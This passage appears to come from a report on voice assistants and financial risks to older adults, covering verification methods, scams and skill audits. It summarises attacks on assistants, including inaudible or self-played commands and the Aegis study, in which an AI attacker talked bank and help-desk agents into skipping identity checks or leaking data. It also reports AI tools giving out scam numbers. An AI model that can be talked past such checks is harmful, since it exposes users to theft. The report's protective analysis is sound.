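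Relatives and carers have more time and opportunity. Zou and colleagues cite research on fraud by relatives. They also note that older adults, especially those who are less confident with technology or have a physical or cognitive impairment, often give relatives or professional carers access to their accounts and devices. Most of these helpers are honest, but a dishonest one could misuse that access.

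It is unclear how much a voice assistant adds to this danger. A son who knows his mother's Amazon password can already shop on his own phone, change the delivery address and read the confirmation emails. The speaker is more useful to someone the family trusts in the house but not with the account, such as a visiting agency carer, who could place an order by voice without knowing a password or card number.

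A carer who places an order by voice would normally be recorded, which might deter some people. But Amazon says that if the account holder has enabled deletion by voice, anyone with access to the device can ask Alexa to delete the account's recordings. The order would remain in the order history, but without the recording a family might not be able to tell who placed it. A carer could also persuade the older person to give the order herself, and the recording would then contain only her voice and sound like an ordinary purchase.

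Neither Zou and colleagues nor Hayashi and Ruggiero document a case in which a relative or paid carer used a voice assistant to exploit an older person financially. The research that Zou and colleagues cite is about abuse by relatives in general and does not identify voice assistants as the means. Hayashi and Ruggiero's example is a real unauthorised order, but it involved a child and a parent. The danger is plausible because exploitation by relatives is common and voice assistants respond to people other than the account holder, but these facts don't show how often such exploitation happens through the devices.

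### Commands from recordings and sounds people do not notice

A person can give a voice assistant commands without being in the room by using a recording or another device to produce the sound. Researchers have demonstrated this in several ways, usually on equipment they controlled. Bolton and colleagues describe the "dolphin attack", in which Zhang and colleagues operated Alexa with voice commands too high-pitched for people to hear. The attack required planning, sophisticated equipment and physical closeness to the device, so Bolton and colleagues considered it a limited threat to users.

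In another experiment, on devices that check the speaker's voice, Turner and colleagues altered a recording of one person's voice so that it could unlock someone else's device. The result is more worrying because they did not need a recording of the owner, but an attacker would still need physical access to the device.

Mitev and colleagues demonstrated a remote attack, called Lyexa, in which the attacker used another internet-connected device in the home to send inaudible commands to the assistant. A malicious Alexa skill provided believable replies so that the user would not become suspicious. Bolton and colleagues thought this increased the threat, since nobody had to stand near the speaker. But the attacker first had to compromise a suitable device in the home, and also needed the malicious skill.

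A smart speaker can respond to commands in the audio it is playing. *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022) and related research tested this on an Amazon Echo Dot, a small smart speaker, and found that an attacker could reliably make the device issue commands to itself. The tests revealed three vulnerabilities, which Amazon acknowledged and at least partially fixed. The results therefore don't show how well the same attack would work on an Echo with current software.

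Researchers have also shown that Alexa and Google Home can be used to place a fake shopping order and open a door by remote command. They attributed the weakness partly to the speakers accepting voice commands when nobody was nearby. A person who never leaves visitors alone with the speaker could still be exposed, although the researchers were demonstrating a possible attack, not investigating a theft.

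Bolton and colleagues suggest three tests for whether an attack is dangerous in practice: whether someone who has not studied the assistant's internal design could carry it out, whether it works without the attacker being nearby, and whether it works repeatedly. The dolphin attack does badly on the first two. Lyexa removes the need to be nearby but takes a good deal more preparation. A grandson who speaks to the Echo in a normal voice has to be in the room, but he needs no expertise and can do it repeatedly. For most families, this is probably a more realistic concern than hidden ultrasonic commands.

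In 2021, Bolton and colleagues knew of no reports of malicious software made specifically for voice assistants and used outside research, though they expected it to appear. That observation is now old and does not cover every kind of covert command. Still, the older adults who told Bonilla and Martin-Hammond that they feared hackers were worried about something researchers have shown to be possible, at least under favourable conditions.

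### What changes when Alexa can complete a booking

Customers can often return an unwanted parcel, but it is hard to get money back for a taxi ride, and a holiday can cost far more than anything most people would order for the kitchen. According to Amazon, the companies that planned to start building new Alexa+ services in late 2026 include Lyft, Virgin Atlantic and Greyhound. As more of them join, a single spoken request could commit the account holder to larger sums.

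A short phrase may be enough to start a payment. Amazon tells developers that a customer can say "Book this hotel" and Alexa+ will begin the checkout, using the earlier conversation to work out which hotel is meant. If an older woman has been comparing hotels and her grandson then tells the Echo to book one, Alexa+ may treat his request as the next step in her conversation.

Alexa+ handles the voice code, the choice of card and the final confirmation itself. Amazon does not let the outside company add its own PIN prompt or ask for card details during this process. This rule makes it harder for a careless company to collect card numbers in conversation, but it also prevents a hotel from adding its own payment check to Amazon's. Alexa+ never sends the company the full card number. Depending on the method, it sends a substitute code or a reference to a card the company already holds.

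Alexa still has several confirmation steps, which vary with the type of purchase. For a local service such as a haircut, Alexa checks the details with the customer before it contacts the business, according to Amazon. Before a restaurant reservation, it asks permission to share details from the customer's profile. For takeaway food, Amazon says a summary shows every item, its price and the total before the customer pays. The summary is useful because Alexa matches a vague request to the most similar menu item, but someone with poor eyesight may not be able to read the screen.

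These questions should prevent many accidental orders. A television presenter's remark might start an order, but the rest of the broadcast is unlikely to contain sensible answers about a delivery time and a total price. The questions are much less useful against someone ordering deliberately, because Alexa asks whoever is speaking, so the grandson who asked for the headphones can also confirm the purchase.

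A confirmation on another device is harder for a visitor to get past. To pay an outside company through Amazon Wallet, a customer must approve access by scanning a QR code or responding to a notification in the Alexa app. If the daughter controls the app, she may learn about a purchase before it goes through. Once she has approved access, Alexa+ offers the default card on her Amazon account. Amazon's guide does not make clear whether she must approve each later purchase the same way.

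The process is different when the customer has stored a card with the outside company. She typically links her account with that company once, on a phone, and Alexa+ can then offer her saved cards at checkout, identifying them by brand and last four digits. Most of the protection comes when she links the account, so a visitor six months later may face only the checks that Alexa+ makes during the conversation.

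Amazon has a commercial reason to keep those checks short. In its payments guide, Amazon encourages companies to reduce "friction", meaning anything that might make a customer abandon a purchase. In 2026 it introduced advertisements on the Echo Show that it says can take a customer "from curiosity to a completed purchase in a single conversation". Fewer interruptions would help people who find screens and forms difficult, but would also give them less time to notice a mistake and give account holders fewer chances to discover that someone else is spending their money.

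After a local service booking, the customer also receives a notification on the device. She can ask Alexa to cancel the booking, but Alexa must first tell her about any fee and get her agreement.

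## Proving who is speaking before money moves

The questions Alexa asks before a booking confirm what somebody wants to buy but don't verify who is speaking. To control who can spend money, a family has to block spoken purchases, require a secret code, have the software compare voices, or approve the payment on a phone. These methods differ in whom they stop, and some are much harder than others for an older person to use.

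### Switching voice purchasing off

The simplest protection is to turn off voice purchasing, which gives the user nothing to remember. Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* explains that the account holder can do this by selecting "No one" in the Alexa app. The grandson who wanted headphones can then no longer order them through the Echo. According to the how-to website Technipages, customers then have to pay on Amazon's website or in its app instead.

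This makes little difference in a household where the daughter does the shopping anyway, but a woman who got the speaker because she can't read a screen would lose one of its most useful functions. The family would also need to check for linked services, such as the pizza company, that the setting may not cover. Make Tech Easier's *How to Avoid Accidental Voice Purchasing with Amazon Alexa* suggests removing the payment cards from the Amazon account. That is more drastic because it also affects ordinary shopping on the website, and the pizza company would still have its own copy of the card.

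### A code spoken aloud

Amazon offers its four-digit voice code "to confirm purchases or prevent accidental orders", according to *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*. Fortune recommended a code as early as January 2017, after the broadcast about the dollhouse. A television programme is very unlikely to include the right four digits, so the code should work well against accidents of that kind.

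However, the code is hard to keep secret because the customer has to say it out loud, whereas at a cash machine she can cover the keypad with her hand. A carer who visits every day can learn the code by overhearing it once.

Somebody could also guess the code. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for checking people's identity online, generally allows no more than 100 wrong attempts in a row before the system must disable that way of logging in. A hundred different guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right six-digit code and a 1 in 100 chance of including the right four-digit code. Amazon does not state in its instructions how many wrong codes Alexa allows. A relative would probably need fewer guesses than a stranger, since many people choose a birthday or a house number.

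Someone with mild cognitive impairment may find it hard to remember a four-digit code. She might forget it and be unable to order anything, or keep it on a note beside the speaker, where any visitor could read it. Losing control of the code can be expensive when the assistant is connected to a bank. Hayashi and Ruggiero reported in 2020 that Axis Bank, in the terms for its Alexa skill, disclaimed responsibility for losses from misuse of the PIN.

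The technology website iDownloadBlog describes an option, on by default, that lets a customer give the code once and then skip it whenever Alexa recognises her voice. The article is undated, so Amazon may have changed this. The option would help someone who struggles with numbers, but it weakens the protection. Security standards distinguish between something a person knows, such as a code, something she has, such as a phone, and something she is, such as her voice. Requiring two of these is safer because a thief has to defeat both. With this option, the voice replaces the code, so a thief who can fool the voice check does not need the code.

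### Letting only recognised voices buy

Amazon can also limit voice purchases to people whose voices it recognises. The account holder selects "Only recognized voices" in the app and chooses who may buy. The grandson's request should then fail even if he has overheard the code.

According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, the setting does not cover digital purchases such as Kindle books, Audible audiobooks and Prime videos. It also excludes Alexa skills and transactions through Amazon Pay, the company's service for paying other businesses with details stored at Amazon. Make Tech Easier warns that a person whose voice Alexa does not recognise can still buy digital content.

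An unwanted audiobook is usually a small loss. The exclusion of skills and Amazon Pay matters more, because a dishonest visitor would prefer a taxi ride or takeaway, which an outside company may provide. The setting therefore works best for the purchases least useful to a thief. Amazon's list of exclusions does not include Amazon Wallet, and it is unclear whether the setting applies there.

Everyone allowed to shop needs a Voice ID, including a new carer who buys the household's groceries. Voice ID does not work for customers who choose not to have their recordings saved, and Amazon's storage of voice samples has led to a court case in Illinois.

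### Two kinds of mistake

Speaker recognition software turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds. It compares this list with one made from the stored sample and calculates a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold the company sets, the software accepts the speaker.

Software that checks a speaker's identity can falsely reject the right person, perhaps because she has a cold, or falsely accept somebody else. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections, and no setting eliminates both. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

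| Invented example | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | 3% | 8% |
| Refusals in 1,000 genuine requests | 30 | 80 |
| False acceptance rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected successes in 20 attempts by other people | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An expected 0.4 successes per household means that if ten households each faced 20 attempts, about four would succeed in total. The stricter threshold would reduce this to one. But if each household also made 1,000 genuine requests, the stricter threshold would refuse 500 more of these across the ten households, or about 167 for each theft prevented.

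That trade-off could be worthwhile for holiday bookings but not for dishwasher tablets. Refusals may also be harder on older users than the figures show. Someone who already worries about her memory may assume she made a mistake, and a family tired of hearing complaints may turn the check off. The example also gives everyone except the account holder the same chance of passing, although a daughter or sister may sound much more like her than a stranger does.

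### Error rates for older and changed voices

Amazon gives no error rates in its instructions for recognised voices, so a family cannot tell how often the check will fail. Researchers have tested other speaker recognition software, but none of the studies discussed here tested Alexa, Siri or Google's assistant.

Researchers usually report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. An equal error rate of 3% means the software rejects 3% of genuine speakers and accepts 3% of impostors at that threshold. The rate is useful for comparing groups, but a company can choose a different threshold for its product.

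On a standard collection of celebrity recordings, the best systems have equal error rates below 1%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite rates of 0.87% and 0.39% in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, but warn that performance can get much worse when conditions differ from those of the test. Short recordings and changes in microphone, distance or speaking style make it harder to verify a speaker. An order spoken across a kitchen may have several of these problems at once.

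*VoxAging* (Ai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tracks ageing through weekly recordings of 293 people, taken from online videos and covering up to 17 years. *SeniorTalk* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains Mandarin conversations among 202 people aged 75 to 85. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Automated Speaker Verification in Alzheimer's Disease* (Ehghaghi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2023) used 7,084 recordings of 659 people from a clinical trial, with the practical aim of catching anyone who had enrolled twice. *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues, 2022) studied people with voice and speech disorders. *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification* (Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues, 2024) compared the same people's speech before and after surgery for oral cancer.

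| Voices tested | Equal error rate | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers over 60, recorded close together in time and then ten years apart (Ai and colleagues) | 2.82%, then 3.12% | Only ten people |
| Mandarin speakers aged 75–85 (Chen and colleagues) | 10.2% to 19.3%, depending on the software and scoring method | No younger group for comparison |
| People in an Alzheimer's trial, aged 70 or under and over 70 (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | 3.62% and 4.20% | Recordings much longer than a typical spoken order |
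| Adults with hoarse or otherwise disordered voices (Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues) | 2.40%, against 3.12% for healthy adults | Different microphones, much younger healthy group |
| Adults with slurred speech (Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues) | 2.91%, against 3.12% for healthy adults | Much younger healthy group |
| Patients before mouth surgery, then with speech from the following month included (Halpern and colleagues) | 1.00%, then 6.35% | Only six people |

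Ordinary ageing seems to be a modest problem. Across all the English speakers, the equal error rate of the most accurate system Ai and colleagues tested rose from 2.89% to 3.87% over ten years. The rise was larger for women (4.15% to 6.77%) than for men (3.54% to 4.09%). The over-60s were the most stable age group, but they numbered only ten, too few for a firm conclusion. An earlier study of 13 adults, which Ehghaghi and colleagues describe, found that recognition scores declined faster from the age of 60. A new voice sample every few years would be a sensible precaution.

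Age may not be the main cause of the much higher error rates in the study by Chen and colleagues. The most accurate system in their study had an error rate of 10.2%, and a version of it had an error rate of 11.2% when Ai and colleagues tested it on Mandarin speakers who were not selected for old age. Both groups of researchers used software originally trained on a collection of celebrity interviews, so it may have been less suited to these recordings.

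Speaker recognition was somewhat less accurate for people with more severe Alzheimer's disease. The equal error rate rose by about 1 to 1.5 percentage points, although one version of this comparison had only 25 people in each group. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that the software scored the voices of different people with moderate or severe disease as more alike than those of healthier people. If that holds more widely, a smart speaker in a care home could have more trouble telling residents apart.

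The overall error rate in the trial was 3.1%, but it was about 5% when the researchers compared only speakers of the same sex. Software can usually distinguish a grandson from his grandmother more easily than two women from each other, so the 5% figure is more relevant to a female carer using an older woman's account. Background noise also raised the error rate, from 2.90% to 3.54%.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that software recognised hoarse voices slightly more easily than healthy ones, perhaps because hoarse voices are more distinctive. That is reassuring for someone who has been hoarse for years and was hoarse when she gave her voice sample. But the researchers did not test whether software trained on a person's clear voice would still recognise her after she became hoarse.

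A sudden change in speech is a bigger concern, and the surgery patients are the nearest comparison to people who have had a stroke. The equal error rate rose from 1.00% to 6.35% when Halpern and colleagues included speech from the month after the operation. It was 3.50% when they instead used speech from about six months after. In a second group of six people, who had smaller tumours, the rate rose only from 0% to 0.13%. A stroke can affect speech differently, so these numbers cannot be applied to it directly.

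*Behavioral Analysis of Pathological Speaker Embeddings of Patients During Oncological Treatment* (2023), another study of oral cancer patients, found that patients' voices moved away from their earlier recordings after treatment, making false rejections more likely, while the rate of false acceptances stayed almost the same. If a stroke has the same effect, an Echo might start rejecting a woman who has just come home from hospital without becoming any easier for a thief to fool. She would need a new voice sample at a time when she may find it hard to ask for one.

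Strong emotion can also change a voice. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average equal error rate across 12 systems of 8.3% when both recordings were emotionally neutral, but 25.6% when a neutral recording was compared with a fearful one. Several of the systems had not been trained to tell speakers apart, so a good commercial product would probably have lower error rates. Still, a frightened person may most need the assistant to respond, which is a good reason to use speaker recognition for purchases but not for calls for help.

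### Why a cloned voice weakens the check

Error rates like these mostly describe people speaking in their own voices. Software can now produce a voice clone, which is artificial speech that imitates a particular person. A system that rarely confuses two strangers might still accept a clone of its owner's voice.

Yang and colleagues argue that the word "voiceprint" encourages people to trust voices too much because it suggests that a voice is as fixed as a fingerprint. The same person sounds different from one day to the next, and different people can sound alike. A high similarity score is therefore evidence about who spoke, not proof. Cloning weakens this evidence because a recording can closely resemble someone's voice even if they never said the words.

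People are not good at telling a cloned voice from a real one. In a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues, described by Yang and colleagues, listeners heard clones of more than 200 people. They judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker about 80% of the time, but correctly identified a recording as artificial only about 60% of the time. In an analysis of earlier studies, people detected fake audio with 62% accuracy, though that estimate came from only eight results. A relative who plays back the recording of a disputed order should therefore be a little careful about saying "that's definitely Mum", even if a clone is an unlikely explanation for most household purchases.

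Automatic detection is difficult too. According to Yang and colleagues, the differences between real and cloned speech vary with the speaker, the sounds and the software that made the clone. A bank or an assistant therefore has no single acoustic sign to look for.

In 2019, criminals reportedly copied the voice of a German energy executive and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to transfer about $240,000. They deceived a person rather than an automatic voice check, and no voice assistant was involved.

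The listening experiments also cannot show how often a clone would get past a bank's automated voice check, which could be better or worse than a human listener at detecting clones. Still, their results make it unwise for a bank to accept a familiar-sounding voice as sufficient proof of identity. Capital One had decided against this by 2020, when Hayashi and Ruggiero noted that the terms for its Alexa skill made clear that the bank did not use a customer's voice to authenticate her.

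A thief with a cloned voice would still need a way to play it within range of a kitchen speaker's microphone. A visitor who has overheard the customer's code is probably a more common risk. But the customer can change a code that someone has learned, unlike her voice.

### Confirming on a phone

A phone can provide the second kind of proof that a spoken order lacks. The customer might approve a notification in an app or give a one-time code that the phone displays. Under NIST's standard, a system must accept each one-time code only once, and a code that depends on the time must change at least every two minutes. A carer who overhears a one-time code cannot use it once the customer has, whereas Amazon's voice code stays the same until somebody changes it.

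NIST does not count one-time codes as resistant to phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up login details, because a customer can read the code to a caller who claims to be from the bank. Some systems avoid this by having the customer's phone prove its identity directly to the genuine service, so there is no code to reveal. A customer who believes a false story can still approve a payment.

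The protection from phone approval also depends on who has the phone. If an older woman leaves hers unlocked, her grandson can order headphones through the voice assistant and approve the purchase himself. Sending approval requests to her daughter's phone prevents this, but the woman may then have to wait until her daughter is free to approve an order, and the daughter will see everything her mother buys through the assistant. An older person who has only a landline cannot use an approval app.

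Phone confirmation is also inconvenient for people who chose a speaker so they would not need a screen. Hayashi and Ruggiero cite research in which people were frustrated when an assistant required confirmation by a method other than speech. In their own simulation, a payment with phone approval took 7.3 seconds. Someone with stiff hands who has left her phone upstairs will need much longer.

### Proposals for easier checks

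Hayashi and Ruggiero proposed in 2020 to remove the phone approval for payments of up to $50. Their system would use motion and light sensors to learn a household's normal routine. When someone asked to send money, a small device in the home would check whether recent activity looked normal.

The bank also had to know that the answer came from the right device. Its computer would send a random number, called a challenge, and the device would combine it with a secret key that only the device and the bank held. The bank could do the same calculation and compare results. Because the number was new each time, a criminal could not record an answer and reuse it. In the simulation, the total time fell from 7.3 to 3.5 seconds.

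This would suit an older user because she would not have to remember or do anything extra. But the sensors would check whether the household was behaving normally, not who was speaking. The system might approve a carer's order while the older woman sat in her usual chair, or reject the woman's own order after a sleepless night. The software was 90% accurate at judging whether someone was at home, but that figure came from four simulated residents. The researchers also tested a method for predicting household activity, using data from a real home in Brazil. The system would also create a detailed record of the user's movements to protect fairly small payments.

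Hayashi and Ruggiero also describe VAuth, which compares the speech an assistant receives with vibrations picked up by glasses, earphones or a necklace. It identified the speaker correctly 97% of the time in a test with 18 people. Many older people already wear glasses or hearing aids, so VAuth might be less of a burden than a separate device, but it fails if the wearer takes the device off.

More recently, Chan and Chan (2026) proposed a more forgiving form of security question in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*. A language model wrote questions from a customer's own records and judged whether her answers had the right meaning, and a second program measured how close each answer was to the expected one. The customer could answer in her own words, so she would not fail for writing "my sister's place in Leeds" instead of the exact address.

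The system accepted 99.5% of correct answers that were worded differently from the expected ones, and its false acceptance rate was 0.1%. The two language models the researchers examined tended to produce questions about the beginning and end of a document, which would make the questions easier to predict. So the researchers divided each document into parts and required questions from each part.

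Chan and Chan argue that this would be less stressful for older users, which is plausible for people who remember events better than passwords. But it could be a poor check for someone with dementia, who may not remember a recent transaction however flexibly the software marks the answers. It also offers little protection against relatives. A son who handles his mother's paperwork may know her records better than she does, so a low false acceptance rate for wrong answers would not stop him.

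### When an AI agent does the checking

As assistants based on language models handle more of these conversations, a thief may try to persuade the software to skip the identity check. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) tested this with simulated voice agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a delivery company. The agents had to verify callers before helping them. Another AI system played the attacker and tried to get past the identity check, obtain private information or gain permissions the caller should not have.

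The researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, each in 250 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The conversations covered five types of attack. The attacker played five characters, including an impatient customer and a confused older person who needed help. The choice of character made little difference to the results.

The agents' access to customer records mattered much more. When an agent could read the records directly, attackers got past the identity check in 9.2% to 18.0% of attempts, depending on the model. When the agent could only send queries to a separate system and never saw the records, no attempt succeeded. The rate of private information leaks also fell to zero, from between 13.6% and 27.8%, likely because the agent could not reveal answers it had never seen.

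Even when access was limited, attackers obtained unauthorised powers, which in a bank could mean a higher credit limit, in 3.2% to 14.8% of attempts. Human attackers were also better than the automated one at getting past identity checks. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Li and colleagues also did not test Alexa+ or any other home assistant.

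The comparison is still useful for designing an assistant that can spend money. A language model can hold the conversation while a separate program checks the code and decides whether a payment may go ahead. A persuasive caller then cannot argue with the program that makes the decision. Amazon's customer instructions do not explain whether Alexa+ separates these jobs when it checks a voice code.

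### Spending limits and alerts

Any of these checks can fail, so it also matters how much a person could lose before somebody notices. A spending limit reduces the damage without identifying anyone. In the invented example above, 20 attempts at the looser threshold produced 0.4 expected successes. If each success could cost $2,000, the expected loss would be $800. A limit of $50 per purchase would reduce it to $20.

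Amazon does not seem to offer such a limit for spoken orders. Its help index, *Shopping with Alexa*, lists instructions for the voice code, Voice ID and turning purchasing on or off, but none for spending limits or alerts. Google lets customers set a limit in its new payment system for AI agents, but that system is separate from its home speakers. A family with an Echo could ask their bank whether it offers a limit, or make a card with a small balance the default for purchases.

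A limit on each purchase would not stop a carer from making many small orders, so a monthly limit would be better. It would have to be high enough to cover the older person's normal spending. If groceries use up the limit, she may have to ask a relative for permission to buy a birthday present with her own money.

Alerts leave an older user free to spend, but they only help after an order is placed. Amazon sends order confirmations, and many banks can text customers when someone uses their card. A quick warning may leave time to cancel a holiday booking, but probably not to get a refund for a pizza. The message also has to reach someone who will recognise the problem. An older woman who rarely checks her email may miss it, and an alert to her son's phone won't protect her if he is placing the orders.

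## Fraudsters who reach users through the assistant

Voice codes and spending limits only cover purchases made through the assistant, so they don't protect an older woman who asks her speaker to phone the bank, reaches a criminal instead and reads out her card number. Because she made the call herself, she has less reason to be suspicious than if a stranger had rung her.

### Calls that reached impostors

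In August 2019 the Better Business Bureau (BBB), an American nonprofit that handles complaints about companies, warned people not to let voice assistants find and call company phone numbers. Criminals had created fake customer service numbers and pushed them to the top of search results, often by buying advertisements, according to Good Morning America's *Beware of asking your smart device to look up a phone number* (2019). An assistant searching for an airline's number might then dial a fake one.

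One woman told the BBB that she was trying to change her seat on a flight and thought she was speaking to the airline. The person on the line mentioned a promotion and asked for $400 in prepaid gift cards. Good Morning America presented her call as an example of the problem but did not report how she found the number or whether she paid.

The BBB later repeated its warning with clearer examples of losses. The Texas newspaper Odessa American printed one caller's account of paying $125 to a fake United Airlines agent to cancel a flight. The impostors promised a refund only after the caller threatened to go to the police, and the money had still not arrived. Another person tried to contact Roku, which makes television streaming devices, by voice search and paid an $80 "activation fee" for a service that does not exist.

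An impostor may also send the caller to a website designed to steal personal information, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Amplifies BBB Warning About Using Smartphones, Devices to Look Up* (2023). A call that costs someone $80 could therefore also lead to identity theft.

The victims whose ages are known seem to have used ordinary web searches. In 2020 AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, described a 75-year-old Californian who searched Google for Amazon's phone number after noticing an odd charge. The man who answered asked for his card and Social Security numbers. The Californian refused to give his Social Security number but bought $150 in gift cards, and stopped only when a shop worker warned him. A 69-year-old from Houston paid for a $1,200 flight with gift cards, then paid again when the fake airline told him the first payment had failed. Colorado's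 attorney general told AARP that Siri and Alexa could give out the same fake numbers. Some older people have probably lost money after asking an assistant, but these cases do not show this directly.

Asking aloud for a customer service number may be riskier than typing the search. A typed search normally shows several results with their web addresses, and AARP advises people to check the address for misspellings. Someone using a speaker without a screen may hear one number and no address. They may also be in a hurry. Amy Nofziger, who directs AARP's support for fraud victims, says in AARP's *How to Steer Clear of Customer Service Scams* that people looking for a customer service number usually have a problem already.

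### False numbers in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Google and Apple have since rebuilt their assistants around language models, but people still reach impostors. In October 2026, The White Hatter, a Canadian group that teaches online safety, reported helping someone who had asked Siri to call a bank and reached a scammer (*When Your Voice Assistant Calls a Scammer*, 2026). This is a single account, and it is unclear how old the person was or whether the phone had the new Siri AI. In April, the fraud-warning blog Scamicide (2026) also told readers not to trust Alexa or Siri for companies' phone numbers.

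Most of the recent evidence comes from typed questions. In *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, Couch-Friedman (2026) reported that Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with search results, was presenting scam call centres' phone numbers as the official lines of major travel companies. Google's more conversational AI Mode did the same. Criminals had planted the numbers on the hacked websites of universities, charities and government bodies.

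Marcia Hannon was organising a trip for six people in their 70s and 80s when the airline Swiss changed a flight. The phone number on their tickets was disconnected, and 47 people were ahead of her in the website's chat queue. She rang a number that Google displayed and signed a form that appeared to come from the airline. American Express then notified her of a $4,500 charge from an unrelated company. The card company had already flagged the charge as suspicious, even though she had approved it.

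Similar reports go back to at least 2025. Android Authority described a business owner who tried to call the cruise line Royal Caribbean and reached a scammer through a Google AI Overview. Another person trying to contact the Indian delivery service Swiggy Instamart reached someone who asked them to share their screen and accept a payment request. The service has no phone line, according to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes the same problem with chatbots, with ChatGPT and Gemini directing people to fake call centres for airlines, travel sites and banks.

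It is hard to say how often this happens. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, estimates how often AI models give wrong numbers, but a wrong number does not necessarily belong to a criminal. For example, a Spanish engineer received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his personal number as that of pharmacies and shops, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*.

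A test of shopping advice is more informative about fraud, though it covered websites and not phone numbers. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes the test, which used questions about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of answers from the AI search service Perplexity, 8% from ChatGPT and 4% from Gemini. Only 9% of the answers that included a risky site warned the shopper away from it.

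None of these tests used Alexa+, Gemini for Home or Siri AI on a speaker. Those assistants may choose phone numbers differently from a chatbot, perhaps more carefully. But Amazon may pass Alexa requests to Bing, so a false number that appears in search results could plausibly reach a user through a speaker.

### Fake help with setting up an Echo

Some fraudsters target people who are setting up a smart speaker. By October 2020 the US government had seized six websites that claimed to help customers activate their Echo devices. The sites offered a fake download of the Alexa app that ended in an error message with a number to call, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Phony Tech Support Websites Used to Defraud Amazon Customers*. The supposed technicians took remote control of the customer's computer, claimed to find faults that did not exist, and charged $99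 or $149 for steps that were free or unnecessary.

Amazon had referred the matter to the government, which handled it as part of its Transnational Elder Fraud Strike Force's work. Officials may therefore have expected older people to be among the victims, but the announcement doesn't give the victims' ages or the number of people who paid.

In 2020 Amazon also sued Robojap Technologies, in Washington state, and Quatic Software Solutions, in India, accusing them of "widespread tech support fraud", as CNN reported. According to GeekWire, Amazon alleged that the companies used apps and websites with names such as "Setup Guide for Echo" to make people think they were downloading the real Alexa app. That October Amazon sued three more companies over similar offers of help, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Accuses More Companies of Alexa Tech Support Scams* (2020). These are Amazon's allegations,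 not findings by a court.

The $99 fee may be a smaller danger than remote access to the victim's computer, which AARP warns a criminal can use to get into the victim's bank account. The mother whose daughter set up her Echo would never have needed the fake helpline, but someone who lives alone and is sent a speaker as a birthday present might well look for a helpline.

### How well Amazon and Google reviewed voice apps

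A dishonest developer could also publish a third-party voice app that asks users for information through the speaker. Amazon reviews skills, as it calls these apps, before customers can use them, and Google did the same for its own. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020) describes how Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested both companies by submitting apps that deliberately broke their content and privacy rules. Amazon approved every one. The researchers removed the offending content after approval so that customers would not encounter it.

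Approval was not good evidence of who had made an app, either. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues found in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* that a developer could publish a skill under a well-known company's name. They also found skills whose names sounded like those of other skills, which could cause Alexa to open the wrong one, but they found no substantial malicious use of such names. Some developers had imitated the names of their own skills to make Alexa more likely to open them.

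*Alexa, Is Dynamic Content Safe?* (McClaran, Walker and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large audit, used a chatbot to talk to popular skills. It looked at "dynamic content", meaning responses that can change without the developer resubmitting the skill to Amazon.

| Audit | Apps examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, their own test apps | 234 for Alexa, 381 for Google's assistant | Amazon approved 234, Google 148 |
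| Cheng and colleagues, published children's apps | 755 for Alexa, 114 for Google's assistant | 31 Alexa skills and one Google app broke the rules |
| SkillExplorer, described by Cheng and colleagues | 28,904 for Alexa, 1,897 for Google's assistant | Over 1,000 skills requested personal information without following the specifications for developers |
| Lentzsch and colleagues | 90,194 for Alexa | Among skills that requested permission to use sensitive data, 23.3% did not fully disclose this in their privacy policies |
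| McClaran and colleagues | 10,407 for Alexa | 797 had problematic dynamic content, including 483 with requests for personal information |

A request for personal information can have a legitimate reason. A weather skill, for example, needs the customer's location. McClaran and colleagues' total includes such requests as well as skills that used a customer's location without permission. The software that identified the requests was correct about 80% of the time in a sample of 50, but the chatbot could not properly open 3,195 of the skills, so it may have missed some problems.

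The results for business and finance skills are more troubling. About 12% of them requested or handled personal information in ways the researchers considered problematic. One skill used stored card details to order a book from Amazon. Another, which tracked credit cards, stored card numbers and kept some of its files in poorly secured online storage, though the researchers found no card numbers there. An honest developer with poor security could therefore expose an older customer to identity theft.

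Both companies responded to the 2020 audit. Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added checks to its approval process. It later told The Next Web (2021) that it also had systems to monitor skills continually after approval. Google removed a problematic app, fixed a fault in its system and paid the researchers a reward. Google shut down all voice apps of this type in 2023, so the Google results are now mainly of historical interest.

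Some evidence suggests that Amazon's review catches simple faults. *SkillScanner* (2023) describes a program that found problems, such as a missing privacy policy, in the code of 14 skills. These problems were gone from the versions customers could use, possibly because Amazon had rejected the earlier ones. But the later audit by McClaran and colleagues found that many questionable skills still got through. The audits used different methods, so comparing their numbers cannot show whether review has improved overall.

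### One voice for many companies

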